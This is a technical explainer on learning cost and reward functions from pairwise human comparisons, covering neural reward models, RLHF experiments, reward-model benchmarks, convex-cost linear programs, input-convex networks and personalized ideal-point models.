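Researchers who fit a quadratic cost must choose its features before the first comparison. Sugar and milk are reasonable features for coffee, but nobody has a similar list for a good summary or a graceful backflip. A summary's length is easy to measure, but two summaries of equal length can differ in whether they get the central fact right. A neural reward model learns both the features and the shape of the function from the comparisons.

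More data also cannot correct a cost function of the wrong form. The drinker who likes coffee either black or very sweet chooses both zero and four teaspoons of sugar over two. A convex cost at two teaspoons is at most the average of its values at zero and four, so it cannot rank two teaspoons last. If the drinker answers both questions equally often and always makes these choices, the best convex fit under the Bradley–Terry model gives all three coffees the same cost and predicts each choice with probability 1/2, no matter how many answers are collected.

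A neural network with two hidden units can represent this drinker:

$$f(s) = -\max(0,\,s-2)-\max(0,\,2-s).$$

Each unit outputs zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other. Black coffee and coffee with four teaspoons both have a cost of −2, while coffee with two teaspoons has a cost of 0, so the model predicts each of the drinker's choices with probability 0.88. Larger weights would bring this probability closer to 1. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs over a bounded range.

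### How the network learns from answers

The network takes in one option and outputs one number, its reward $r$. For each comparison, the training software runs the same network on both options and puts the difference between the two scores into the same logistic function and cross-entropy loss $L$ as for a quadratic cost. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer, the slopes of $L$ with respect to the two scores are

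$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(\text{chosen})}=-(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(\text{rejected})}=1-p.$$

Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Writing $\theta$ for the weights and $\varepsilon$ for the step size, one comparison changes them as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\varepsilon\,(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(\text{chosen})-\nabla_\theta r(\text{rejected})\big].$$

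The update pushes the chosen option's score up and the rejected option's score down. The size of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the answer, so it is 0.05 for an answer given a probability of 0.95, and 0.95 for one given 0.05. Unlikely answers, including mistakes, therefore change the network most.

Reward models for text start from a language model that has already learned to predict the next word. As Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey, developers replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score. That score is a weighted sum of the numbers with which the language model represents the prompt and the answer. The smallest GPT-2 model uses 768 of these numbers, and GPT-3 uses 12,288. Training only the new layer would fit a linear reward on fixed features. Developers usually train all the layers, so the comparisons change the features as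 well as their weights, and nobody has to list the features by hand.

### Scoring one option or judging two

A network can instead take in both options and predict the winner. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pairwise reward modelling, and calls scoring each answer separately pointwise modelling. Many pairwise models are language models that write a critique of the two answers before giving a verdict. Judging the options together seems to improve agreement with people. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared models' judgments of robot behaviour with human ratings of 1,000 test cases. The paper's own model reached a correlation of 0.55 when it judged pairs and 0.42 when it scored options one at a time.

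However, a pairwise model gives a controller no function to minimise. Choosing among 16 answers takes 16 evaluations with a pointwise model, but comparing every pair takes 120, and the verdicts may form a cycle with no winner. A verdict can also depend on which answer comes first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, shows each pair to generative judges in both orders and averages the results. Developers can still train a language model against a pairwise judge by rewarding it for beating answers from a fixed reference model, but the training target depends on which reference model they choose.

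Scoring each option separately also limits which preferences a model can represent. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), separate scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of options. Circular preferences among three options, each at odds of two to one, give a sum of $3\log 2$, so no pointwise network of any size can fit them.

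### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that neural reward models could be practical. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that the reward was linear in hand-coded features, or equal to the distance from an unknown target behaviour, which is close to the ideal point assumption. Christiano and colleagues instead trained networks on simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and on Atari games, where the input was the screen image.

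Three processes ran at the same time. A reinforcement learning program, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its total reward, controlled the robot or played the game. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and chose the better clip, called a tie or said they could not tell. The reward network kept refitting to these answers and supplied the program's reward. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its individual moments, so the network could learn rewards for single moments from judgements of whole clips alone.

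For most experiments, Christiano and colleagues averaged the normalised outputs of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the answers. They generally asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. They also changed the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which turns a predicted probability $p$ into $0.9p+0.05$. In the original model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the difference between two clips grows, but a person can press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious.

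| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but uneven |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Cheetah robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

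On the robot tasks, human answers were half to fully as efficient as answers computed from the true reward, except on one task, where they did better. The instructions for that task told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The Atari results varied more. In the racing game, the program learned to pass cars better from human answers than from the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

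Contractors took only three to five seconds per answer, and 5,000 answers cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for the computing. However, each result with human answers on the robot tasks came from a single training run, so it could have been partly luck.

The robot tasks are also weak evidence against a fixed form. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards in those tasks were all second-degree polynomials of the input features, and that a simpler method would have been enough for those tasks alone. The backflip supports their case better, since nobody had a formula for its reward. However, the evidence for its success is a video, and the researchers answered the 900 comparison queries themselves.

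### Reward models for language

Developers still use the same basic loss, but on far more data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million pairs of answers. Human annotators took part only in the first stage, which produced about one million pairs. Language models and earlier reward models then checked and relabelled public data, using similar human-labelled pairs as a guide, so most of the training set is not a record of human choices.

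Their experiments suggest that the quality of the comparisons matters more than the number. Training on an extra 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model, but a model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had almost nine times as many parameters. Labels were also more useful when annotators had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. These labels raised the average test score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers.

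Many researchers work on a smaller scale. For example, *RRC* (2026) trains reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters in a single pass over 40,500 human-labelled pairs. Others reuse an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its rewards from a Skywork model and collects no new human labels.

Reward models are usually tested for accuracy on pairs or small groups of answers they have not seen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) gives the model one correct and three incorrect answers to most prompts and checks whether the correct one scores highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The strongest model in the comparison, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions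 such as "Answer without the letter u".

Skywork models remained strong in 2026. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), one had the best average on three general benchmarks, scoring 90.3 compared with 87.2 for a judge that used written criteria. The judge did better on precise instructions, scoring 81.9 compared with 64.1. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a Skywork model an average of 76.9 on a harder set of tests, where the next best system averaged 68.5. The general-purpose language models in that comparison date from 2024, so it does not show how pointwise models compare with the best judges of 2026.

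Many of these tests have a verifiable right answer. Predicting which answer a person will like is harder. *DualEval* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, checked two reward models against pairs in which people had picked a clear winner, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
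| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement between people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels, but a model could exceed it. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual expert about 86% of the time.

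A single score per answer hides such disagreement, whatever the shape of the function. Wang and colleagues replace the score with a distribution of possible rewards, from which they draw 32 samples. With the same data and starting model, this raised the average test score from 62.3 to 66.2. The spread of the samples also helps identify less reliable predictions. On one test of helpfulness, excluding the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%.

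High accuracy is useful when a developer wants to pick the best of several finished answers. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on this task, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and success. The link was much weaker when they used reward models to train a language model, where it mattered more whether the two models shared the same origin.

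### How the choice of pairs shapes the reward

An unrestricted network can fit whatever pattern the comparisons contain, including patterns that come from the way developers build the pairs. Often a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward the Bradley–Terry loss extracts from such data. They first assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. With unlimited data, the learned reward of an answer $y$ is then

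$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$ and $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of $N$ answers. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the language model's answers that are no better than $y$. If each individual answer is rare, $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is about $N F(y)^{N-1}P_{\text{base}}(y)$, and so

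$$r(y)\approx (N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}.$$

The learned reward therefore depends on an answer's rank among the answers the language model tends to write. How much better it is than its neighbours has no effect. The order is correct, but the gaps grow with $N$. For an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median, the formula gives:

| Answers per prompt, $N$ | Gap in learned reward | Implied probability of preferring the better answer |
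|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% |

The judge and the judge's taste are the same in every row, so the last column does not measure the strength of a preference. The gaps also depend on the language model that writes the answers. The gap between two answers is wider when the language model often writes answers of intermediate quality.

In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same batch as the chosen one. The chosen answer is then always the better of the two, and an unrestricted function can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the scores in every pair. Limiting the size of the scores prevents this, and the result then approaches the formula above as $N$ grows.

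A larger $N$ widens the gaps, which makes each comparison more informative, but it leaves fewer comparisons among mediocre answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when generating answers is the bottleneck. Their analysis builds on *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), which starts from the distribution of the comparisons instead of assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds.

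### When numerical scores are available

Sometimes a developer already has a numerical score for each answer, from a human rater or a program, and can fit the reward model to those scores directly or only to the differences between answers to the same prompt. In the 2017 experiments, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

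In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain when each approach works better. They suppose a score is the sum of a part that depends on the answer and a part that depends only on the prompt. For example, a rater might give two answers to an easy question 8 and 7, and two answers to a hard question 4 and 3. The difference is 1 in both cases. A model fitted to the raw scores must also account for the four-point drop between the questions, and if its form is too restricted to do so, the error can distort its ranking of the answers. Fitting differences removes this problem because the prompt's part cancels.

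The cancellation also discards information. If the scores contain no such disturbance and the answers to each prompt are nearly all equally good, the differences carry little information, and direct fitting does better. Lee and colleagues observed both outcomes in a simulation. For linear models, they prove error bounds that favour differences when the disturbance is large but favour neither method in general.

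They then tested linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its answers, using 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing. They measured *regret*, the amount by which the selected answer's reward fell short of the best available. Fitting differences gave lower regret once each prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%, depending on which of three reward models supplied the scores. These experiments used squared error on numerical differences, so it is still an open question whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley–Terry loss.

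### What the flexible approach gives up

A developer cannot check the weights of a neural reward model the way Xu and Davenport checked their odd ideal applicant. Chen and colleagues describe such models' scores as opaque, and developers have to find errors by testing. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a test that varies the style of the answers to see whether a model still recognises the better content. The accuracy of one model with 70 billion parameters fell from 80% to 54% when the style made the choice hard. The accuracy of the best Skywork models fell much less.

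A flexible reward model also does not separate a person's considered judgment from habit. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a steady preference for familiar formats or short answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even when it reverses the ranking the person would give after careful thought. A different network would not help, because several explanations fit the same comparisons equally well.

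An unrestricted network also usually needs more comparisons. For the three masses on springs, 1,000 comparisons were enough to fit a quadratic cost almost perfectly. The Atari networks needed thousands of comparisons for each game, and the Skywork models used millions. The tasks differ too much to compare these numbers directly. Pretraining also reduces the need for new data, since the language model already represents much of what people notice in a text.

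Finally, a search may not find the option with the lowest predicted cost. In the coffee example, a search that starts at one teaspoon of sugar stops at black coffee, which has a predicted cost of −2. A search that starts at three teaspoons keeps adding sugar, because the predicted cost keeps falling in a straight line beyond the coffees that the drinker tasted. At ten teaspoons, it is −8. The network fits all the drinker's answers, but its predicted cost is lowest when the cup holds as much sugar as it can. A designer can limit the search to options like those people have judged and repeat it from many starting points, but usually cannot tell whether a better option remains. A more thorough search is also more likely to find options whose cost the network underestimates.

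## The case for keeping convexity and learning the rest

A quadratic cost avoids the spurious local minima that can trap a search over an unrestricted network, but it is far more restrictive than the search requires. For instance, it makes a teaspoon too much sugar exactly as bad as a teaspoon too little, and two teaspoons too much exactly four times as bad as one. Some researchers therefore impose only convexity and learn the rest from the comparisons.

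Using a convex cost also assumes that people never find a mixture of two options worse than the worse of the two. *CUT* (Argyris, Morton and Figueira, 2014) argues that in many settings this is more natural than assuming that each feature contributes separately to the total. For example, a home buyer may value each extra square metre less than the last, but value floor space more near the city centre, where friends are more likely to visit. A convex cost can represent this interaction, but a sum of separate terms cannot.

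### Testing whether any convex cost fits

A linear program can test whether any convex cost at all agrees with a set of answers. Suppose that the comparisons involve $m$ options, $x_1,\dots,x_m$. The program gives each option an unknown cost $f_i$ and an unknown slope vector $g_i$, and looks for values that satisfy

$$f_j \ge f_i+g_i^\top(x_j-x_i)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

$$f_i\le f_j-1\quad\text{whenever the person chose } x_i \text{ over } x_j.$$

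The first line holds for every convex function, because such a function never drops below a plane that touches it from below. The second line makes the costs agree with the answers. The margin of 1 is harmless, because multiplying every cost and slope by the same large enough number widens any positive gap to at least 1.

If the program has a solution, one can build a convex cost from it by taking the highest plane at each point:

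$$f(z)=\max_i\,\big\{f_i+g_i^\top(z-x_i)\big\}.$$

A maximum of planes is convex. At each option $x_j$, its own plane has height $f_j$ and no other plane is higher, so the maximum equals $f_j$ there. The program therefore has a solution exactly when some convex cost fits all the answers.

The program correctly has no solution for the drinker who likes coffee black or very sweet. Let $f_0$, $f_2$ and $f_4$ be the costs of zero, two and four teaspoons, and let $g$ be the slope at two. The first line requires $f_0\ge f_2-2g$ and $f_4\ge f_2+2g$, which add up to $f_0+f_4\ge 2f_2$. The drinker's answers require $f_0+f_4\le 2f_2-2$. No costs satisfy both inequalities.

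To allow for mistakes, one can let answers violate their margins and minimise the sum of the violations, which is the hinge loss. The problem is still a linear program. If linear inequalities describe the permitted options, finding the best one is also a linear program, which minimises a number $t$ that must be at least as high as every plane at the chosen option. This approach therefore shares the two main advantages of the quadratic cost, an easy fit and an easy search, without fixing the cost's form.

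However, the program grows quickly, reaching 999,000 convexity constraints with 1,000 options. Passing the test can also be weak evidence of convexity. If no option is a mixture of the others, each is a corner of the set, and a steep enough plane through any option stays below the costs of all the others, whatever those costs are. The program then accepts every set of answers that contains no cycle. Many of 40 coffees described by sugar and milk are mixtures of others, but almost none of a few thousand texts described by hundreds of numbers are, so convexity alone rules out almost nothing for the texts.

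### How one answer extends to a ray

Where options do lie among one another, convexity extends each answer to options that nobody has judged. Suppose that a person prefers $x$ to $y$, and let $z=y+t(y-x)$ be a point beyond $y$ on the ray from $x$, with $t>0$. Then $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$, and is the mixture $(tx+z)/(1+t)$. Convexity gives

$$f(y)\le\frac{t f(x)+f(z)}{1+t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(z)\ge f(y)+t\,\big(f(y)-f(x)\big).$$

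The last bracket is positive, so $z$ is worse than $y$. For example, a drinker who prefers one teaspoon of sugar to three must like four even less.

If the person prefers several options $x_1,\dots,x_q$ to $y$, the rays combine into a cone. By the same argument, every point $y+\sum_i t_i(y-x_i)$ with non-negative $t_i$ is at least as bad as $y$. Every mixture of the preferred options is better than $y$. Suppose a drinker rejects a coffee with three teaspoons of sugar and three centilitres of milk, (3, 3), in favour of (1, 3) in one comparison and (3, 1) in another.

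| Coffee | Compared with (3, 3) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Better | Halfway between the two chosen coffees |
| (5, 4) | Worse | Inside the cone, as is every coffee with more of both |
| (1, 1) | Undecided | The convex costs $s+m$ and $(s+m-4.1)^2$ both fit the answers and disagree |

Here $s$ is the sugar and $m$ is the milk. Assuming a quadratic cost with equal weights would also determine the answer in the last row, because the two answers would then imply that the ideal is below two on both features, and (1, 1) would be closer to it. Without that assumption, more questions remain open, but the remaining conclusions hold for every convex cost.

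*Solving the Discrete Multiple Criteria Problem using Convex Cones* (Korhonen, Wallenius and Zionts, 1984) uses this argument in a method for choosing from a list. The method assumes that more of every feature is better, so a cone also eliminates any option with less of every feature than some point inside it. It starts with arbitrary positive weights for the features and finds the option with the highest weighted total. The person compares this option with its neighbours, and the method removes every option that falls in or below one of the resulting cones. It then finds new weights that agree with the answers and repeats until one option remains. *Using convex preference cones in multiple criteria decision making and related fields* (Nasrabadi, Dehnokhalaji and colleagues, 2019), a review co-written by Korhonen and Wallenius, describes a later version in which the person also compares invented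 options, which can widen the cones. In simulations, this version with a rule for stopping early generally found the best option in fewer than 20 comparisons.

Argyris and colleagues point out that cones miss some conclusions. If a drinker prefers one teaspoon of sugar to three, the cone shows that four and five teaspoons are both worse than three but does not compare them with each other, even though four is better than five under every convex cost that fits the answer. The linear program finds all such conclusions. To check whether the answers imply that A is better than B, one adds the constraint $f_B\le f_A$. If the program then has no solution, A is better under every convex cost that fits.

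Argyris and colleagues built an interactive procedure on this idea, using a concave reward instead of a convex cost. At each step, the person compares the best option so far with the one that could beat it by the most under some reward function that fits their answers. The procedure stops when no remaining option could be better. Seven professional analysts used it to choose a flat in Paris from a list of 100. They also said how strong each preference was, which gave the procedure extra constraints. All seven continued to the end, which took 21 rounds on average, although they had usually seen their final choice after about ten.

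Two of the analysts gave answers that no concave reward could fit, and both chose to withdraw them. One later explained that he had been applying a cut-off to the number of rooms, which conflicts with convexity as well as with a quadratic form.

### Convex preferences without a convex cost

The cone method needs less than a convex cost. It needs only *convex preferences*, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of them:

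$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)z)\le\max\{f(x),f(z)\}.$$

A cost with this property is *quasi-convex*. Every convex cost is quasi-convex, but some quasi-convex costs are not convex. For example, the cost $\sqrt{|s-2|}$ has a single dip at two teaspoons of sugar, but it is not convex because it flattens out on both sides. In this case, squaring the cost gives $|s-2|$, which is convex and ranks every coffee in the same order.

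Some convex preferences cannot be repaired in this way, a result that Argyris and colleagues trace to Bruno de Finetti (1949) and Werner Fenchel (1953). The known examples include preferences whose lines of equal cost are straight but not parallel. For example, someone might judge lemonade only by its concentration, in grams of sugar per litre of water, and prefer it weak. The features are the amounts of sugar and water. Mixing two lemonades gives a concentration between the two, so the preferences are convex.

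Now suppose that a convex cost represented them, and write $h(c)$ for the cost of concentration $c$. Take one litre of water with $c$ grams of sugar, where $c$ is above 1, and $t$ litres with $t$ grams. Their midpoint has concentration $(c+t)/(1+t)$, and convexity requires

$$h\!\left(\frac{c+t}{1+t}\right)\le\tfrac12 h(c)+\tfrac12 h(1).$$

As $t$ shrinks towards zero, the concentration on the left approaches $c$, but its cost stays at or below the average on the right, so the cost must jump by at least $\tfrac12(h(c)-h(1))$ at $c$. This holds for every $c$ between 2 and 3, so the cost would have infinitely many jumps of at least $\tfrac12(h(2)-h(1))$ there. The rise from $h(2)$ to $h(3)$ is finite, so no convex cost exists.

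The difficulty disappears when the list of options is finite. *Concave utility on finite sets* (Richter and Wong, 2004) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for preferences on such a list to have a concave reward, and *Remarks concerning concave utility functions on finite sets* (Kannai, 2005) constructs one directly from convex preferences. When there are no ties, one construction works through the options from best to worst. It gives each option a cost above all the planes already placed, then places a plane through that cost, tilted steeply enough to pass below the costs of all better options. A suitable direction for the tilt exists because, under convex preferences, no option is a mixture of better ones.

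A finite set of answers from the lemonade drinker would therefore pass the convex-fit test, but the costs may have to rise very steeply from one option to the next. The steepness does not matter if only the order is needed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, stretching the costs to make them convex changes the predicted choice probabilities.

When more of every criterion is better, a smaller linear program can test for convexity alone. Nasrabadi and colleagues explain that, for each rejected option, the program checks whether there are non-negative weights that give every option preferred to it a higher weighted total. Suppose three options score (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1) on two criteria, and a person prefers both outer options to the middle one. The first option has a higher total than the middle one only if the second weight is more than twice the first, and the third option does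 only if the first weight is more than twice the second. No weights meet both conditions, so the preferences cannot be convex. If they were, the person would prefer the midpoint of the outer options, (1.75, 1.75), to the middle option, even though the middle option is better on both criteria.

### Input-convex networks

The linear program stores a separate plane for every option. A neural network can represent the same kind of function with a fixed number of weights, and a developer can train it on small batches of comparisons. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, worked out which constraints on the weights guarantee that the output is convex. Each layer computes

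$$z_{i+1}=g_i(W_i z_i+V_i x+b_i),$$

where $x$ is the option, $z_i$ holds the outputs of the previous layer, and $g_i$ is the activation function. In the first layer, the term with $z_i$ is absent. The network's output is convex in $x$ if all entries of every $W_i$ are non-negative and every $g_i$ is convex and non-decreasing. The common activation $\max(0,\cdot)$, called a ReLU, meets this condition. The entries of $V_i$ and $b_i$ can have any sign.

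The proof goes layer by layer. A unit's input in the first layer is linear in $x$ apart from a constant, and therefore convex. In any later layer, the input $h(x)$ is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, plus a linear term and a constant, so it is convex whenever the previous layer's outputs are. Applying the activation preserves convexity:

$$g\big(h(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)z)\big)\le g\big(\lambda h(x)+(1-\lambda)h(z)\big)\le\lambda g(h(x))+(1-\lambda)g(h(z)).$$

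The first step holds because $h$ is convex and $g$ never decreases, and the second holds because $g$ is convex. The argument then repeats up to the output.

The sign constraint excludes the drinker who likes coffee either black or very sweet. The network that fitted this drinker had two hidden units, $\max(0,s-2)$ and $\max(0,2-s)$, each with an output weight of −1. With output weights of +1, the cost becomes $|s-2|$, which fits a drinker whose ideal is two teaspoons. With weights of 3 and 1, an extra teaspoon adds three times as much to the cost as a missing one, which no quadratic cost with the same ideal can represent. A second layer can compute $\max(0,|s-2|-1)$, which fits a drinker who is equally happy with anything from one to three teaspoons.

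The direct connections $V_i$ from the option to every layer are unusual. An ordinary network does not need them, since its hidden units can pass the input along. To carry a number $s$ through ReLU units, though, a network has to compute $\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)$, and the minus sign violates the constraint. With the direct connections, the network can represent any maximum of planes. If $m$ is the maximum so far and $p$ the next plane, then

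$$\max(m,p)=p+\max(0,\,m-p).$$

The weight on $m$ is positive, and $p$ is computed directly from the option, so an input-convex network with enough layers can reproduce any cost that the convex-fit program finds.

Training works as it does for any neural reward model, except that the entries of $W_i$ must stay non-negative, for example by setting any negative entries to zero after each update. Fitting the weights is no longer a convex problem, so training may not find the best ones. A poor fit could then mean either that the person's preferences are not convex or that the training went badly, an ambiguity that the linear program avoids.

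Finding the best option is a convex problem, but gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, suits it poorly. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so the slope need not shrink near the minimum, and gradient descent has no obvious point at which to stop. Amos and colleagues instead build a lower bound from planes that touch the function and solve a small problem over those planes at each step. About five steps were typically enough to do much better than gradient descent, and the lower bound also limits how much worse the current option can be than the best. They tested the networks on labelling, image completion and control, but not on human comparisons.

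They also designed a version that is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in others. An ordinary network processes the unrestricted inputs and rescales the convex part's hidden units by non-negative factors, which preserves convexity. This version suits preferences that depend on circumstances. For example, a drinker's cost could be convex in sugar and milk but vary freely with the time of day. This doesn't hinder the search for the best drink, because the search only adjusts the sugar and milk.

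Some evidence suggests that requiring convexity reduces the amount of data needed. Turan, Mdoe and Jäschke (2023), in *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control*, trained networks to predict the total cost that a controller would still incur after its next step. With an accurate prediction, the controller can plan one step ahead instead of many. The true function was convex, and the controller needed much less training data to choose reasonably accurate actions with an input-convex network than with an ordinary one. However, the networks learned from numerical costs, which carry more information than comparisons, and human preferences may not be convex.

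Turan and colleagues also describe a problem that can affect any cost made of linear pieces. The lowest piece may be level, so that many options tie for best even though the true cost has a single minimum. A controller may then pick any of them and perform badly near its target. To make the minimum unique, they add a quadratic term $x^\top Px$ with a positive definite $P$. The term must not exceed the true cost, or the network would have to learn a non-convex correction. They derive a safe $P$ from the controller's known objective, but an engineer who has only comparisons has no such objective. Too large a $P$ would pull the best option away from the one the person prefers and towards a point the engineer chose.

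### A quadratic cost for each context

Another way to add flexibility is to keep the quadratic form and let its parameters depend on the circumstances. In *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, Masti, Basciani and colleagues train a network that takes in only the context $c$ and outputs the parameters of a cost over the options:

$$f(x,c)=\tfrac12x^\top H(c)\,x+q(c)^\top x,\qquad H(c)=S(c)\,S(c)^\top.$$

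The network outputs the matrix $S$ and the vector $q$. For any $S$, $v^\top SS^\top v=\lVert S^\top v\rVert^2$ is never negative, so the cost is convex in every context. If $H$ is invertible, the ideal point is $-H^{-1}q$, which can change with the context. The relationship between context and preferences can take any form the network can represent, while the cost in each context remains as easy to minimise as any other quadratic.

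Training uses the hinge loss on pairs of options from the same context. Replacing $S$ with $SR$, for any orthogonal matrix $R$, gives the same $H$, so $S$ is not unique, unlike the triangular factor that Krupa and colleagues fit. Masti and colleagues see this as an advantage because training can find any of many equally good solutions.

The example is a plan for assigning COVID-19 patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. A plan has 216 decision variables, some of which are yes-or-no decisions about opening temporary facilities. The context is a single number that could stand for the intensity of the pandemic. Without compression, the network would have to output 46,656 matrix entries and another 216 numbers for each context.

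To reduce this, Masti and colleagues use *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of sample plans varies most. They describe each plan by its position along 30 such directions, $z=W^\top(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the samples. The network then needs only 900 matrix entries and 30 further numbers. After training, they convert the cost back to the original variables:

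$$H_x=WH_zW^\top,\qquad q_x=Wq_z-H_x\mu.$$

The converted cost is still convex, and the solver applies all the original limits on capacity and demand. However, the cost depends on a plan only through the 30 compressed numbers. It is constant in the other 186 directions, so two plans that differ only in those directions get the same cost even if a person would strongly prefer one, and minimizing the cost does not favor the better plan.

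Masti and colleagues considered input-convex networks but rejected them because the planning problem includes whole-number decisions. Standard solvers can handle this problem when the cost is quadratic. A general convex network would make it fully non-linear, and solvers for non-linear costs with whole-number decisions are rare and often unreliable.

This objection is weaker for ReLU networks. Amos and colleagues show that a linear program can minimise an input-convex ReLU network exactly. It treats each hidden unit as a variable that must be at least zero and at least as large as the unit's input. Because the weights on hidden units are non-negative, raising a unit above its true value cannot lower the output, so the program's minimum is the network's minimum. If the decisions must be whole numbers, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, the same type of problem as the original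 hospital plan. However, the program grows with the network, and Amos and colleagues consider it impractical for their own uses. Masti and colleagues did not compare the two approaches. They tested their method with a formula in place of a human judge, and in most contexts its plans scored better on that formula than the original ones.

### An ideal point in a learned space

The methods above place convexity in the features that describe an option, which makes little sense for text. The numbers with which a language model represents an answer form a list like any other, but the average of two such lists need not correspond to any answer. PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, keeps the ideal point and learns the space in which to measure distances. In its version A, the cost of answer $x$ to prompt $c$ for user $i$ is

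$$\lVert\phi(x,c)-\phi(a_i)\rVert^2.$$

The function $\phi$ is a small neural network, shared by all users, on top of a language model. The vector $a_i$ represents the user's ideal. (Chen and colleagues call the formula a reward, although they note in their preprint that lower values are better.) If $\phi$ simply multiplied its input by a matrix $A$, the result would be the familiar quadratic cost with weight matrix $A^\top A$.

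Learning a separate ideal point for every user would take too many answers, since each one has as many coordinates as the language model's representation. PAL therefore describes each user as a mixture of $K$ prototype users, with ideal points $p_1,\dots,p_K$:

$$a_i=\sum_{k=1}^K w_{ik}\,p_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K w_{ik}=1.$$

In the coffee example, suppose one prototype is coffee with no sugar or milk and the other is coffee with four teaspoons of sugar and four centilitres of milk. A user with weights 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of (1, 1). Training fits $\phi$ and the prototypes to everyone's answers together, but fits each user's weights to that user's own answers, so two users with opposite tastes get different weights. The two prototypes cannot represent someone who wants four teaspoons of sugar and no milk, because that ideal does not lie on the line segment between them.

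More prototypes cover more tastes but need more answers from each user. In simulations with several hidden prototypes, Chen and colleagues found that a model with several prototypes was about 7% more accurate than a model with one, but that modelling differences between users could reduce accuracy when each user had answered few questions.

In version B, each prototype $k$ has a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a direction, so that a user can want different things from different prompts. The cost is the inner product of the answer's representation, scaled to length 1, with the user's mixture of these directions:

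$$\Big\langle\phi(x),\sum_k w_{ik}\,g_k(c)\Big\rangle=\sum_k w_{ik}\,\langle\phi(x),g_k(c)\rangle.$$

This is still an ideal point model, because for representations of length 1, ranking answers by an inner product with a vector $v$ is the same as ranking them by distance from $-v$. A new user needs few comparisons because, as the right-hand side shows, the user's cost for an answer is a weighted average of the costs assigned by the $K$ prototypes. Once $\phi$ and the directions are fixed, fitting the weights with the cross-entropy loss is a small convex problem. In one test on summaries, where preferences depended on length, 20 comparisons per new user were enough to match the accuracy for existing users.

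PAL has no weights for a person who has not yet answered anything, so Chen and colleagues suggest starting with the average of existing users' weights. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on individual preferences, uses a modified version of PAL in which a network predicts the weights from the person's five most recent posts.

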